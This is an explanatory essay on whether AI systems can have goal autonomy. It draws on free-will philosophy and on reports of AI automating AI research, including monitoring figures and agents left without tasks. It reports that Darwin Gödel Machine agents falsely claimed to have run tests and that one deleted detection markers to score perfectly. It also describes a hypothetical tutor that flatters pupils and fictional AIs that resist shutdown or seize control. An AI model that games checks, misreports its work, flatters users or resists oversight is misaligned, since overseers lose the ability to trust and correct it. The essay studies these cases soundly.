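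Chance doesn't make a person responsible for her decision. If a random event in her brain tipped it toward the right choice, she was just lucky. Strawson makes this reply to Robert Kane, who held that people partly make themselves in difficult choices whose outcome nothing fixes beforehand. A self that stands apart from her character and makes the final decision wouldn't make her responsible either, since that self would also decide as it does because of how it is.

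These steps apply to AI agents as well as humans. An agent that rewrote its own values would have to use its existing values to choose the new ones, and its first values would have come from training. If the Basic Argument rules out self-direction for the agent, it also rules it out for the woman with the ten-pound note.

The argument also concerns an unusually strong kind of responsibility. Strawson says it would make sense of the idea that God could justly punish some people in hell and reward others in heaven. Compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, reject step 2. They say, roughly, that the woman is responsible as long as no threat, compulsion or hypnotist's command made her act. Strawson answers that this isn't the responsibility most people believe they have. Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument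 for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it.

Whether a machine can have goal autonomy doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. Strawson grants that people can change how they are in certain respects, and denies only that this could make them ultimately responsible. The woman deliberately came to care more about strangers. If that counts as revising a goal, then a machine could in principle revise one too, whoever supplied its initial values.

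### Ernie and the goddess

Someone might object that a grandmother's influence is nothing like an engineer's, because the grandmother didn't design the woman's mind to produce a particular donation. The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case in which a designer does almost exactly that, and Fischer quotes it in full in *The Zygote Argument remixed*.

A goddess called Diana lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years and knows enough to work out how to cause it. She creates a zygote, a fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, and arranges its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform an act that brings the event about. Thirty years later, Ernie is sane, well informed and self-controlled. He thinks carefully, judges that the act is best, and performs it.

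The first premise of Mele's zygote argument is that Ernie isn't free or responsible for anything, because of how Diana produced his zygote. The second is that, in a universe like Diana's, there is no significant difference between how his zygote came to exist and how any other does. It follows that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele doesn't endorse this conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

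Mele uses the case to discuss freedom in a deterministic universe, but it is also useful for thinking about machines. Ernie is as thoroughly designed as an agent could be, yet he has every ability that a self-directing person could want. He can deliberate, so if his design deprives him of self-direction, it must do so in some other way.

One reply accepts that Ernie is free. Fischer begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who have a son, Ernie, after their contraception fails. Their failed precautions surely don't affect whether he acts freely thirty years later. It also wouldn't matter if they had wanted a baby, or a baby of a particular kind, or had even conceived him at that moment because they believed he would then perform the act. Fischer sees no reason for the answer to change when Diana replaces the parents. He admits that someone could start instead from the intuition that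 Diana's Ernie is unfree and conclude that the couple's Ernie is unfree too. He calls this a stalemate and thinks each starting point weakens the other.

The other reply is to find a difference between design and ordinary causation. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Some philosophers hold that Bernie is freer because his actions don't result from anyone else's will. The difficulty is that the two men have the same thoughts and abilities, and differ only in something that happened before either was born.

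On Mickelson's account, Ernie is unfree because he didn't create himself, not because of the laws of nature. But Bernie didn't create himself either, so this explanation leads back to Strawson's argument and gives no reason to treat designed minds differently from others.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report that Fischer later suggested that people who think manipulated agents aren't responsible may really be noticing that these agents lack autonomy. He thinks someone can be responsible without being autonomous. If so, Ernie could deserve blame for his act and still not direct himself. Anyone who wants to apply these cases to machines would still have to say what kind of autonomy Ernie lacks and whether Bernie has it.

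### What an agent can do now

Harry Frankfurt thought an agent's autonomy depends on its present structure. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he writes that how autonomous a choice is doesn't depend on "the origin of the conditions" that led to it. On his best-known account, people have desires about their desires. One smoker wants a cigarette but wishes this craving didn't move her, while another is happy to be someone who smokes. The second acts on a desire she endorses, and for Frankfurt it makes no difference where her craving or her endorsement came from.

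A machine would meet this standard if it could endorse or reject its own goals and act accordingly. A language model would not meet it just by writing that it approves of its goals, because those statements might have no effect on what it does next. One would have to check whether the model behaves differently when it disapproves of a goal.

Another of Mele's cases shows an awkward consequence of Frankfurt's view. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. One night, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of a killer named Chuck, who had deliberately made himself cruel. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon. On Frankfurt's account, she acts as freely as Chuck does. Many people can't believe this and conclude that at least some facts about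 an agent's past must matter to whether it acts freely.

In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, as Wheeler summarises it, Daniel Dennett argues that a person can control something without controlling every cause that acts on it. A footballer can't control the wind, but if she knows how it is blowing, she can use it to bend a free kick into the goal. Someone can also influence an agent predictably without taking away its control of itself. A baker who puts warm bread by the door knows that more people will come in, but the customers still decide whether to buy any.

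If people can control themselves without controlling the weather, perhaps they can also do so without having controlled their own origins. This removes one reason for denying self-direction to machines. It doesn't show that any machine has goal autonomy, though. A driverless taxi also corrects for wind it can't control, but its rider chose the destination.

Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, gives an account meant for machines as well as people. She noticed that AI researchers had two opposing intuitions. If an agent only reacts to its immediate surroundings, the surroundings seem to be in charge. If it follows a plan that somebody installed, it seems to be a puppet. Boden reconciles the two by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, with three measures:

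- *Experience*: how far the agent's response depends on inner mechanisms that its own past has shaped.
- *Self-generation*: how far those mechanisms arose within the system instead of being imposed from outside.
- *Revision*: how far the agent can reflect on the mechanisms and selectively change them.

Her examples of self-generation show why a machine made by humans can still have some self-direction. In Craig Reynolds's simulation of birds, each bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its neighbours' average velocity and moves toward the centre of the nearby group. None of these rules is about forming a flock, but the birds form one, which splits around obstacles and rejoins on the far side. In another project, researchers used simulated evolution to develop insect-like robots with eyes and whiskers. When a task didn't require whiskers, the robot's network could lose its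 connections to them, and the eyes could take over the spare units. The researchers set up the evolutionary process but didn't plan that result.

A large language model would meet some criteria for self-direction better than others. Training shapes almost everything it does, but copies of the model share the same training, and many learn nothing permanent afterwards. Programmers write the learning procedure and choose the data and rewards, but they don't write the mechanisms that training produces. A model in use can revise a plan or its notes, but it usually can't change the parameters set during training.

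Boden gives more weight to an agent's past than Frankfurt does, since experience and self-generation both concern how the agent's mechanisms came about. Her account therefore offers a different answer to the worry about engineered robots. Engineering is only the start of a machine's history, and what the machine later learns and changes can make it more autonomous.

Wheeler objects that Boden's measures don't adequately cover the capacity for life-planning that he requires of a fully autonomous agent. A chess program might do well on all three measures by developing its own style, discovering strategies nobody had taught it and rewriting the ones that failed. It would still have no goal autonomy if it couldn't ask whether chess was worth playing.

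Wheeler thinks it may be possible to give machines this capacity in steps. Philosophers often describe a self partly by its *pro-attitudes*, the desires, values and beliefs through which it approves of or prefers some things. He cites a proposal by Niker, Reiner and Felsen that the brain takes on new pro-attitudes by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities that AI researchers also use. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that nursing is the right career for her. She then has a good week on a hospital ward, which she considers three times as likely if nursing is right for her as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%, and she may change her plans.

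But the calculation requires some standard for what makes a career right. A frightening night when she saved a patient counts in favour of nursing if she wants to help people, but against it if she wants a quiet life. A machine could therefore use Bayesian inference to revise many of its plans without changing its deepest standards. Wheeler adds that someone would still have to explain what makes a life-plan the agent's own, and whether forming one requires consciousness.

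### The missing premise and a trained model

Anyone who argues that a machine can't direct itself because others made it has two options. They can say that getting one's first goals from elsewhere always rules out self-direction, in which case people don't have it either. Or they can add a premise about something makers do to machines that doesn't happen to ordinary people. Stephen Kearns, whom De Marco and Cyr discuss, poses a similar dilemma about manipulation. Either manipulation takes away someone's freedom, which makes her relevantly different from everyone else, or it doesn't, and the manipulator is an unnecessary part of the story.

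To test the possible premises, imagine a company that trains a model to tutor children. The company wants the model to care whether pupils learn, and rewards it for answers that pupils rate highly. The model comes to care about learning, as intended, but also about being liked, which nobody intended, so it flatters pupils. Suppose that the tutor, like Ernie, can reflect on its goals and revise them. Probably no existing model can do this fully, but supposing that the tutor can lets us ask whether its origin would still be an obstacle to self-direction.

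*The designer's intention.* Robyn Repko Waller proposes that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intended the act and intervened to bring it about, unless the person got the other agent to do so. Applied to self-direction, this would mean that the tutor directs itself less when it teaches, as its designer intended, than when it flatters, which its designer didn't intend, although the same training produced both goals. A careless company's models would also be more self-directed than a careful company's, just because their training had more unintended results.

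De Marco and Cyr find the same problem in Sally's case. In one version, another neighbour, Henry, sees her disposing of George's body, and she kills him too. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second killing, but she hardly seems more responsible for it than for George's death. In another case, a strange electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman called Natalie much as the psychologists changed Sally. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the psychologists' intentions can't fully explain why Sally isn't.

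Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do. The company knows that its training tends to make models helpful, but it can't work out what the tutor will tell each pupil, and it didn't foresee the flattery. So if Ernie lacks self-direction because Diana has perfect foresight, that reason doesn't apply to the tutor. The reason is also odd, because it implies that the company could take away the tutor's self-direction by buying a better forecasting program, without changing the tutor.

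Gideon Yaffe says that a manipulator limits a person's life in a way that impersonal causes don't, because the manipulator tracks how she turns out and corrects her if she strays. He compares someone raised in a dark room by a captor who wants her to be docile with someone confined and conditioned in the same way by misfortune. If the two women start to think for themselves, the captor will correct his prisoner, but nobody will correct the other.

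This describes AI training rather well. If the company notices the flattery, it can adjust the rewards and train the tutor again, and it can keep doing so after pupils start using it. But suppose the company publishes the model for anyone to download and then goes out of business. Nobody would be tracking a copy on a stranger's computer. By Yaffe's test, that copy would gain self-direction, although its numbers would be exactly the same as before.

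De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally seems no freer if the psychologists die immediately after the operation. A further problem comes from Frankfurt's best-known thought experiment, in which a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain, ready to make him choose a certain option if he is about to choose anything else. The man chooses that option for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist never steps in. Many philosophers think the man is responsible for his choice, which suggests that someone who is merely ready to interfere doesn't make a person's decision any less their own.

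If the company retrains the tutor whenever it gives up a goal, the tutor can't keep any goal the company dislikes. This continuing control seriously limits the tutor's goal autonomy, but the limit comes from the company's present power over the tutor. Someone who stole the model could limit it in the same way without having made it.

Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie isn't free because he is Diana's tool. She lists typical signs that one agent is another's tool, not all of which have to be present. The first agent covertly ensures that the second behaves in certain ways without his consent, has an interest in that behaviour, and could have produced different behaviour if she had wanted to. Without her, the second agent wouldn't have had the same psychology, or perhaps wouldn't have existed. She bypasses his reason or shapes it to suit her ends, and he has no comparable influence over her.

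The tutor shows several of these signs, even if the company openly publishes what it trains the tutor to do. This premise also identifies a real difference between most machines and most people, since companies usually build models to do a job and parents usually have other reasons for having children. But a king may have a son only to secure the succession and raise him from birth to rule, and the prince might still decide he doesn't want the throne. Whether the tutor could likewise decide it didn't want to teach depends on how it can think and what it can change, and its maker's purpose doesn't determine the answer.

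Other philosophers, including Mele, explain Sally's case by saying that her new values bypassed her ability to assess and accept them. On this account, the past matters even without a manipulator, so it also covers Natalie and the storm. It doesn't cover Ernie, because he had no such ability to bypass when Diana arranged his atoms.

The tutor's first training is like Ernie's case in that no agent with values of its own to assess existed beforehand. The premise therefore doesn't imply that the tutor's first goals prevent it from directing itself, just as it doesn't imply this about a child's first wants. The premise does count against later training that replaces the values of a model already able to assess them. If the tutor could already assess its values when the company retrained it to stop flattering pupils, that retraining would interfere with its self-direction more than the training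 that had taught it to flatter them.

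## Whether an AI system could create itself

If a company left the training of its tutoring models to other AI systems, its wishes would reach each new tutor only indirectly, through those systems. Some people expect AI development to go this way, and they sometimes call the result AI that builds itself. In the strict sense, *self-creation* would require a system to be its own source, which takes more than removing people from the work.

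### Four machines from fiction

Fiction has shaped many people's idea of a machine that breaks free of its makers. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people made from a substance that behaves like living matter. Old Rossum, who discovers the substance, wants to use it to prove that God is unnecessary. A younger Rossum, an engineer, simplifies the design to include only what a worker needs. The factory then sells robots as cheap labour, and governments buy them as soldiers.

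In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots eventually kill every human but one. The play attributes this to a scientist at the factory, who secretly altered some of the robots after the manager's wife asked him to make them more human. But it doesn't explain how a change in a robot's physiology becomes a wish to rule the world. The robots also can't make more of themselves, because the manager's wife has burned the only copy of the recipe, and they beg the last man alive to rediscover it. Only the final scene, in which two robots fall in love, hints that they may be able to reproduce without his help.

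HAL 9000, in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft on an American mission to Jupiter. HAL wrongly reports a fault in the ship's antenna, learns that the two astronauts on duty plan to disconnect it, and kills everyone on board except one of those two. It justifies this by the importance of the mission. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL breaks down because people gave it two instructions it couldn't reconcile, to give the crew accurate information and to hide the mission's real purpose from them. On that explanation, HAL never acquires a new final goal.

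Colossus, from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, is a computer that the American government commissions to control its nuclear missiles. Its designers seal it off so that nobody can interfere with it. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, it discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two machines fire missiles when their governments cut the link between them. Colossus then takes control of the world and announces that it has prevented war, as its makers built it to do. It exceeds its authority but arguably still carries out the task it was given, which is close to Wiener's worry about the purpose people put into a machine.

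In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is a defence system that a company called Cyberdyne builds for the American military. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it learns rapidly and becomes self-aware. When its frightened operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. The film doesn't explain why self-awareness would make a machine want to survive. Skynet might resist only because it can't defend the country while switched off, in which case survival would be an instrumental goal that serves the task people gave it. If it instead wants survival for its own sake, the film doesn't explain how it came to want that.

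People therefore made all four and chose their first tasks. Nothing HAL and Colossus do in these stories requires a new final goal. Rossum's robots seem to acquire one, and Skynet may, but their stories show the revolt in much more detail than any change of goals behind it.

### Why the first system has an outside cause

In the film *Terminator 2*, Skynet comes close to creating itself. Cyberdyne's engineers develop the technology for Skynet by studying the remains of a robot that Skynet sent back from the future, so Skynet is one of the causes of its own existence.

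An AI system can't create itself without time travel. A cause has to exist before its effect, so the system would have to act before it existed. One AI system can build another, which builds a third, but any such chain has a first member, because computers have existed for less than a century. The causes of that first system lie outside the chain.

The argument resembles Strawson's regress, but it concerns existence rather than responsibility, so people who reject his view of responsibility can still accept it. It proves only that the first system had an outside cause, which needn't be a maker. The first living cells also had causes, and most biologists don't think anyone designed them. We know from history that AI did have makers, because people built the first computers and wrote the first programs.

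Even a program that rewrites every line of its own code does not create itself. If it is still the same program afterwards, it already existed and has only changed itself. If it is a new program, the old one made it.

### How much of people's influence lasts

The causal argument doesn't support the conclusion that people will always determine what AI systems do. Italian will always have come from Latin, yet no ancient Roman has any say in how Italians speak. Similarly, AI will always have come from people, even if they someday lose their influence over it.

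Human influence could fade quickly over successive generations of AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people specify everything they want from the first system, and that each generation passes on 90% of what it received to the next. About 35% of the original specification (0.9¹⁰) would remain after ten generations, and less than 1% after 44.

This assumes that nobody corrects anything along the way. Suppose instead that people inspect each new generation and restore a fraction *r* of whatever is missing. If *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the share present in generation *n*, then

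*s*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 0.9*s*<sub>*n*</sub> + *r*(1 − 0.9*s*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The first term is what the new system inherits, and the second is what people put back.

| Generations after the first system | Nobody corrects anything | People restore a tenth of what is missing | People restore half of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 69% | 91% |
| 10 | 35% | 58% | 91% |
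| 20 | 12% | 53% | 91% |

The share keeps falling toward zero unless people correct it. Even a little correction makes it level off, at about 53% if people restore a tenth of what is missing and about 91% if they restore half. In this model, whether people's influence lasts depends more on whether they keep checking AI systems than on how faithfully the systems copy one another.

The numbers are made up, and real specifications aren't lists of equally important items that disappear at a steady rate. Losing one restriction, such as a rule against deceiving users, could matter more than losing a hundred preferences about tone. Losing people's specifications also wouldn't give a system goal autonomy. If its goals had drifted because of copying errors, it wouldn't have chosen them, just as people didn't choose the sound changes that turned Latin into Italian.

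Accurate copying could also be a problem, because a system would pass on the goals it actually has, even if people meant it to have different ones. By the finality argument, a system that builds its successor has a reason to give the successor its own goals. A tutor that had learned to seek pupils' approval might build another tutor that sought it too. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warns of a related danger, that the rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. The essay also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which capable and well-behaved models find solutions that people have missed, or stop development if they can't find any.

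### What AI contributes to building AI

In practice, people still make many of the choices. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders have given a higher figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

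These are the company's own figures, and writing code is different from deciding what the code should do. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its essay. The company's engineers can now give Claude a goal without specifying a method, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

Claude does best where somebody has fixed the goal and the measure of success. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs wouldn't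 gain as much.

A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap the researchers closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

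Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. This result is less impressive because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

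In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without any human). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a job under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a job from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

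None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. It would have complete operational autonomy over a very large job, including the choice of many smaller tasks within it. This wouldn't show that the system had chosen its final goal, because its company could have told it what to improve. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) therefore overstates the article, which notes that people still supervise Claude.

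OpenAI described a similar division of labour that month in a post titled *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

There is less evidence from outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model produced much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit Anthropic's own account of models that are better at carrying out research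 than at judging it.

### What an outside review found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this.

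The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A twelvefold gain for each person is hard to reconcile with a roughly twofold gain for the company, unless people overestimate how much AI helps them or something other than their own work limits progress.

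The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of that work almost instantly. The other 10 hours still take as long as before, so the project can't go more than 10 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into it, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

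People could therefore lose influence over AI development without any machine taking it from them. As AI speeds up everything else, each hour of human checking holds up more work, and a company in a race has a reason to cut those hours. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Monitoring software examined each action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The low number could mean that the software filters well or that it misses things, and the figures alone can't show which. In terms of the invented calculation, people can restore only the missing parts that they or their software detect.

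METR found that people still controlled the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

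Outsiders can't fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the available data come mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their real work.

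Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. The company told investors that it based the decision on what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. Doubling the pace of research would not show that AI systems work independently, since people could still be choosing every line of research.

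### A program that rewrites its own code

The most literal examples of self-improvement come from smaller experiments. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program called a Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would be useful. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for real software. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, tests changes instead of proving them useful, and keeps a growing collection of programs, somewhat like an evolving population.

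It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, some instructions and a few simple tools for running commands and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. An outer program picks a parent from the collection, favouring agents that have scored well and have few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at test problems and proposes an improvement.
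3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program gives the edited copy a set of programming problems and records its score.
5. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the collection, even if it did worse than its parent.

Weaker agents stay in the collection because a change that lowers an agent's score may make a better change possible later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real reported bugs in real software. The first agent solved 20%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and had learned to produce several solutions and pick the best.

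The system rewrote the code that did the rewriting, but it changed only the agent's tools, instructions and ways of working. Zhang and colleagues fixed the rest, including the language model, which did most of the difficult work and stayed the same throughout. They also chose the test that decided what counted as an improvement, so an agent could change how it repaired software but couldn't choose to get better at something else. They wrote the outer program that selected parents and kept the collection, and they supplied the computers, with limits on running time and access.

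One result shows that this separation can break down. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they hadn't, so Zhang and colleagues gave the system the separate aim of reducing these false claims, which they detected using special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, without solving the problem. Part of the scoring depended on code that the agent could edit, so people hadn't fixed the standard as firmly as they thought. The agent was still following the standard it had been given, but it had found an unintended way to score well.

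Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could also retrain the language model. The system could then change the goals the model learned in training. People would still set the direction as long as they chose the test and no agent could tamper with it. If the system also chose the test, people would set the direction only through the standards the system started with.

### Forecasts of a successor built without people

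Anthropic calls the end point of this trend recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. This would be one system building another, despite the title of Anthropic's essay. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Progress might stall if more computing power and data don't produce good research judgement, or if there aren't enough chips and electricity. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and believes the evidence points toward a future in which AI does most of the work while people still set the direction and judge the results.

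In May 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, estimated a chance of about 30% that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% that one would do so by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark's estimates are one person's judgement, and he has a stake in one of the companies involved. Building a successor without people would also go far beyond the work Anthropic measured in August, all of which involved people. But the share of work that Claude leads had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

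Even if Clark's forecast comes true, people may keep a good deal of influence. They could let a model build its successor unaided, then test the successor and refuse to use it. But they could lose most of their influence while formally remaining in charge if they approved each new model without understanding it well enough to notice what had changed.

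## What AI agents do when nobody gives them a task

People choose what to improve in nearly all the work that AI systems now do on AI. To find out whether a system could set its own goal, researchers have tried not giving it one. Some build systems with a special mechanism for choosing goals. Others connect an ordinary language model to a few tools, give it no task, and record what it does.

### Machines built to generate goals

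*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward. An autotelic agent rewards itself for reaching goals it has generated, so it can practise without anyone giving it a task.

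Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact description of the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress toward it. Suppose a robot arm can push a block along a table. *z* might be the position 30 cm, and *R* might be 1 if the block ends up within 2 cm of that position and 0 if it doesn't. The agent repeats a loop:

1. It observes the situation.
2. A goal generator picks a goal, such as 30 cm.
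3. A policy, the function that selects the agent's actions, takes both the situation and the goal as input, so it produces different movements for 30 cm and 50 cm.
4. The agent scores the result with *R*. This is its internal reward.
5. It uses the scores to improve the policy.

If the block ends up at 40 cm, the agent scores 0 for that attempt, but it can still store the attempt as a successful example of how to reach 40 cm.

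Besides the policy, such an agent could learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible, which goal to try next and how to recognise success. The simplest autotelic agents only choose which goal to try next, and their designers fix the rest. In the example, engineers decided that goals are positions on the table and that getting within 2 cm counts as success. More advanced agents learn more of these things themselves.

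Even when nobody gives an agent a task, engineers usually decide what makes a goal worth trying. Suppose they tell the agent to practise wherever it is improving fastest. If its success rate has risen from 20% to 50% at the 30 cm position but has stayed at 5% at 50 cm, it will choose 30 cm. That position is an instrumental goal, which the agent picked only as a means to the improvement its engineers told it to seek. The agent lacks goal autonomy because it can't decide that improvement isn't worth having.

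Whether a program counts as autotelic can also depend on how people describe it. Agent57, a reinforcement learning program, starts each training episode by selecting how much weight to give its internal and external rewards. Its developers didn't call this choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues say that Agent57 counts as autotelic if one treats the selection mechanism as part of the agent, but the program runs the same way under either description.

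### Eighteen runs without a task

Language models have no separate goal generator, but they can write down a plan and follow it. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from four companies three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. It couldn't run code or change anything outside the experiment.

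Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups:

| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Built projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on its own workings | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 agent began by writing an outline of how ant colonies behave. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have copied this to find short paths. The agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the steps in text and found four bugs.

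A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending the operator a message. Instead, it read its notes first, then planned a new experiment in which it would predict only the type of action. An Opus 4.1 agent considered the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. It wrote that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship, and later turned to theories of consciousness.

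No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. That is only weak evidence of how such agents would behave with more time and stronger tools.

Some models behaved similarly in every run, as all six GPT-5 and o3 runs built projects and all three Opus 4.1 runs turned to philosophy. Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, at 0.2 or lower, so some similarity between repeated runs is expected. But low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at zero and each of its runs fell into a different group.

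The agents' instructions also weren't neutral. They told the agent it could do what it wanted, but they also called it "designed for continuous exploration" and said it must "proactively choose what to explore". Exploring was arguably its task, in which case studying ants was one way of doing it. The operator influenced some runs too. When the Opus agent brought in Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent switched to scientific theories. The agent also had no way to stop, because the software started a new cycle whenever it finished one.

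### Other models and other instructions

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to propose a task whenever its user hadn't supplied one. Over several unsupervised runs, it proposed writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to test whether numbers were squares. These are common programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues concluded that the choices followed patterns in the training data.

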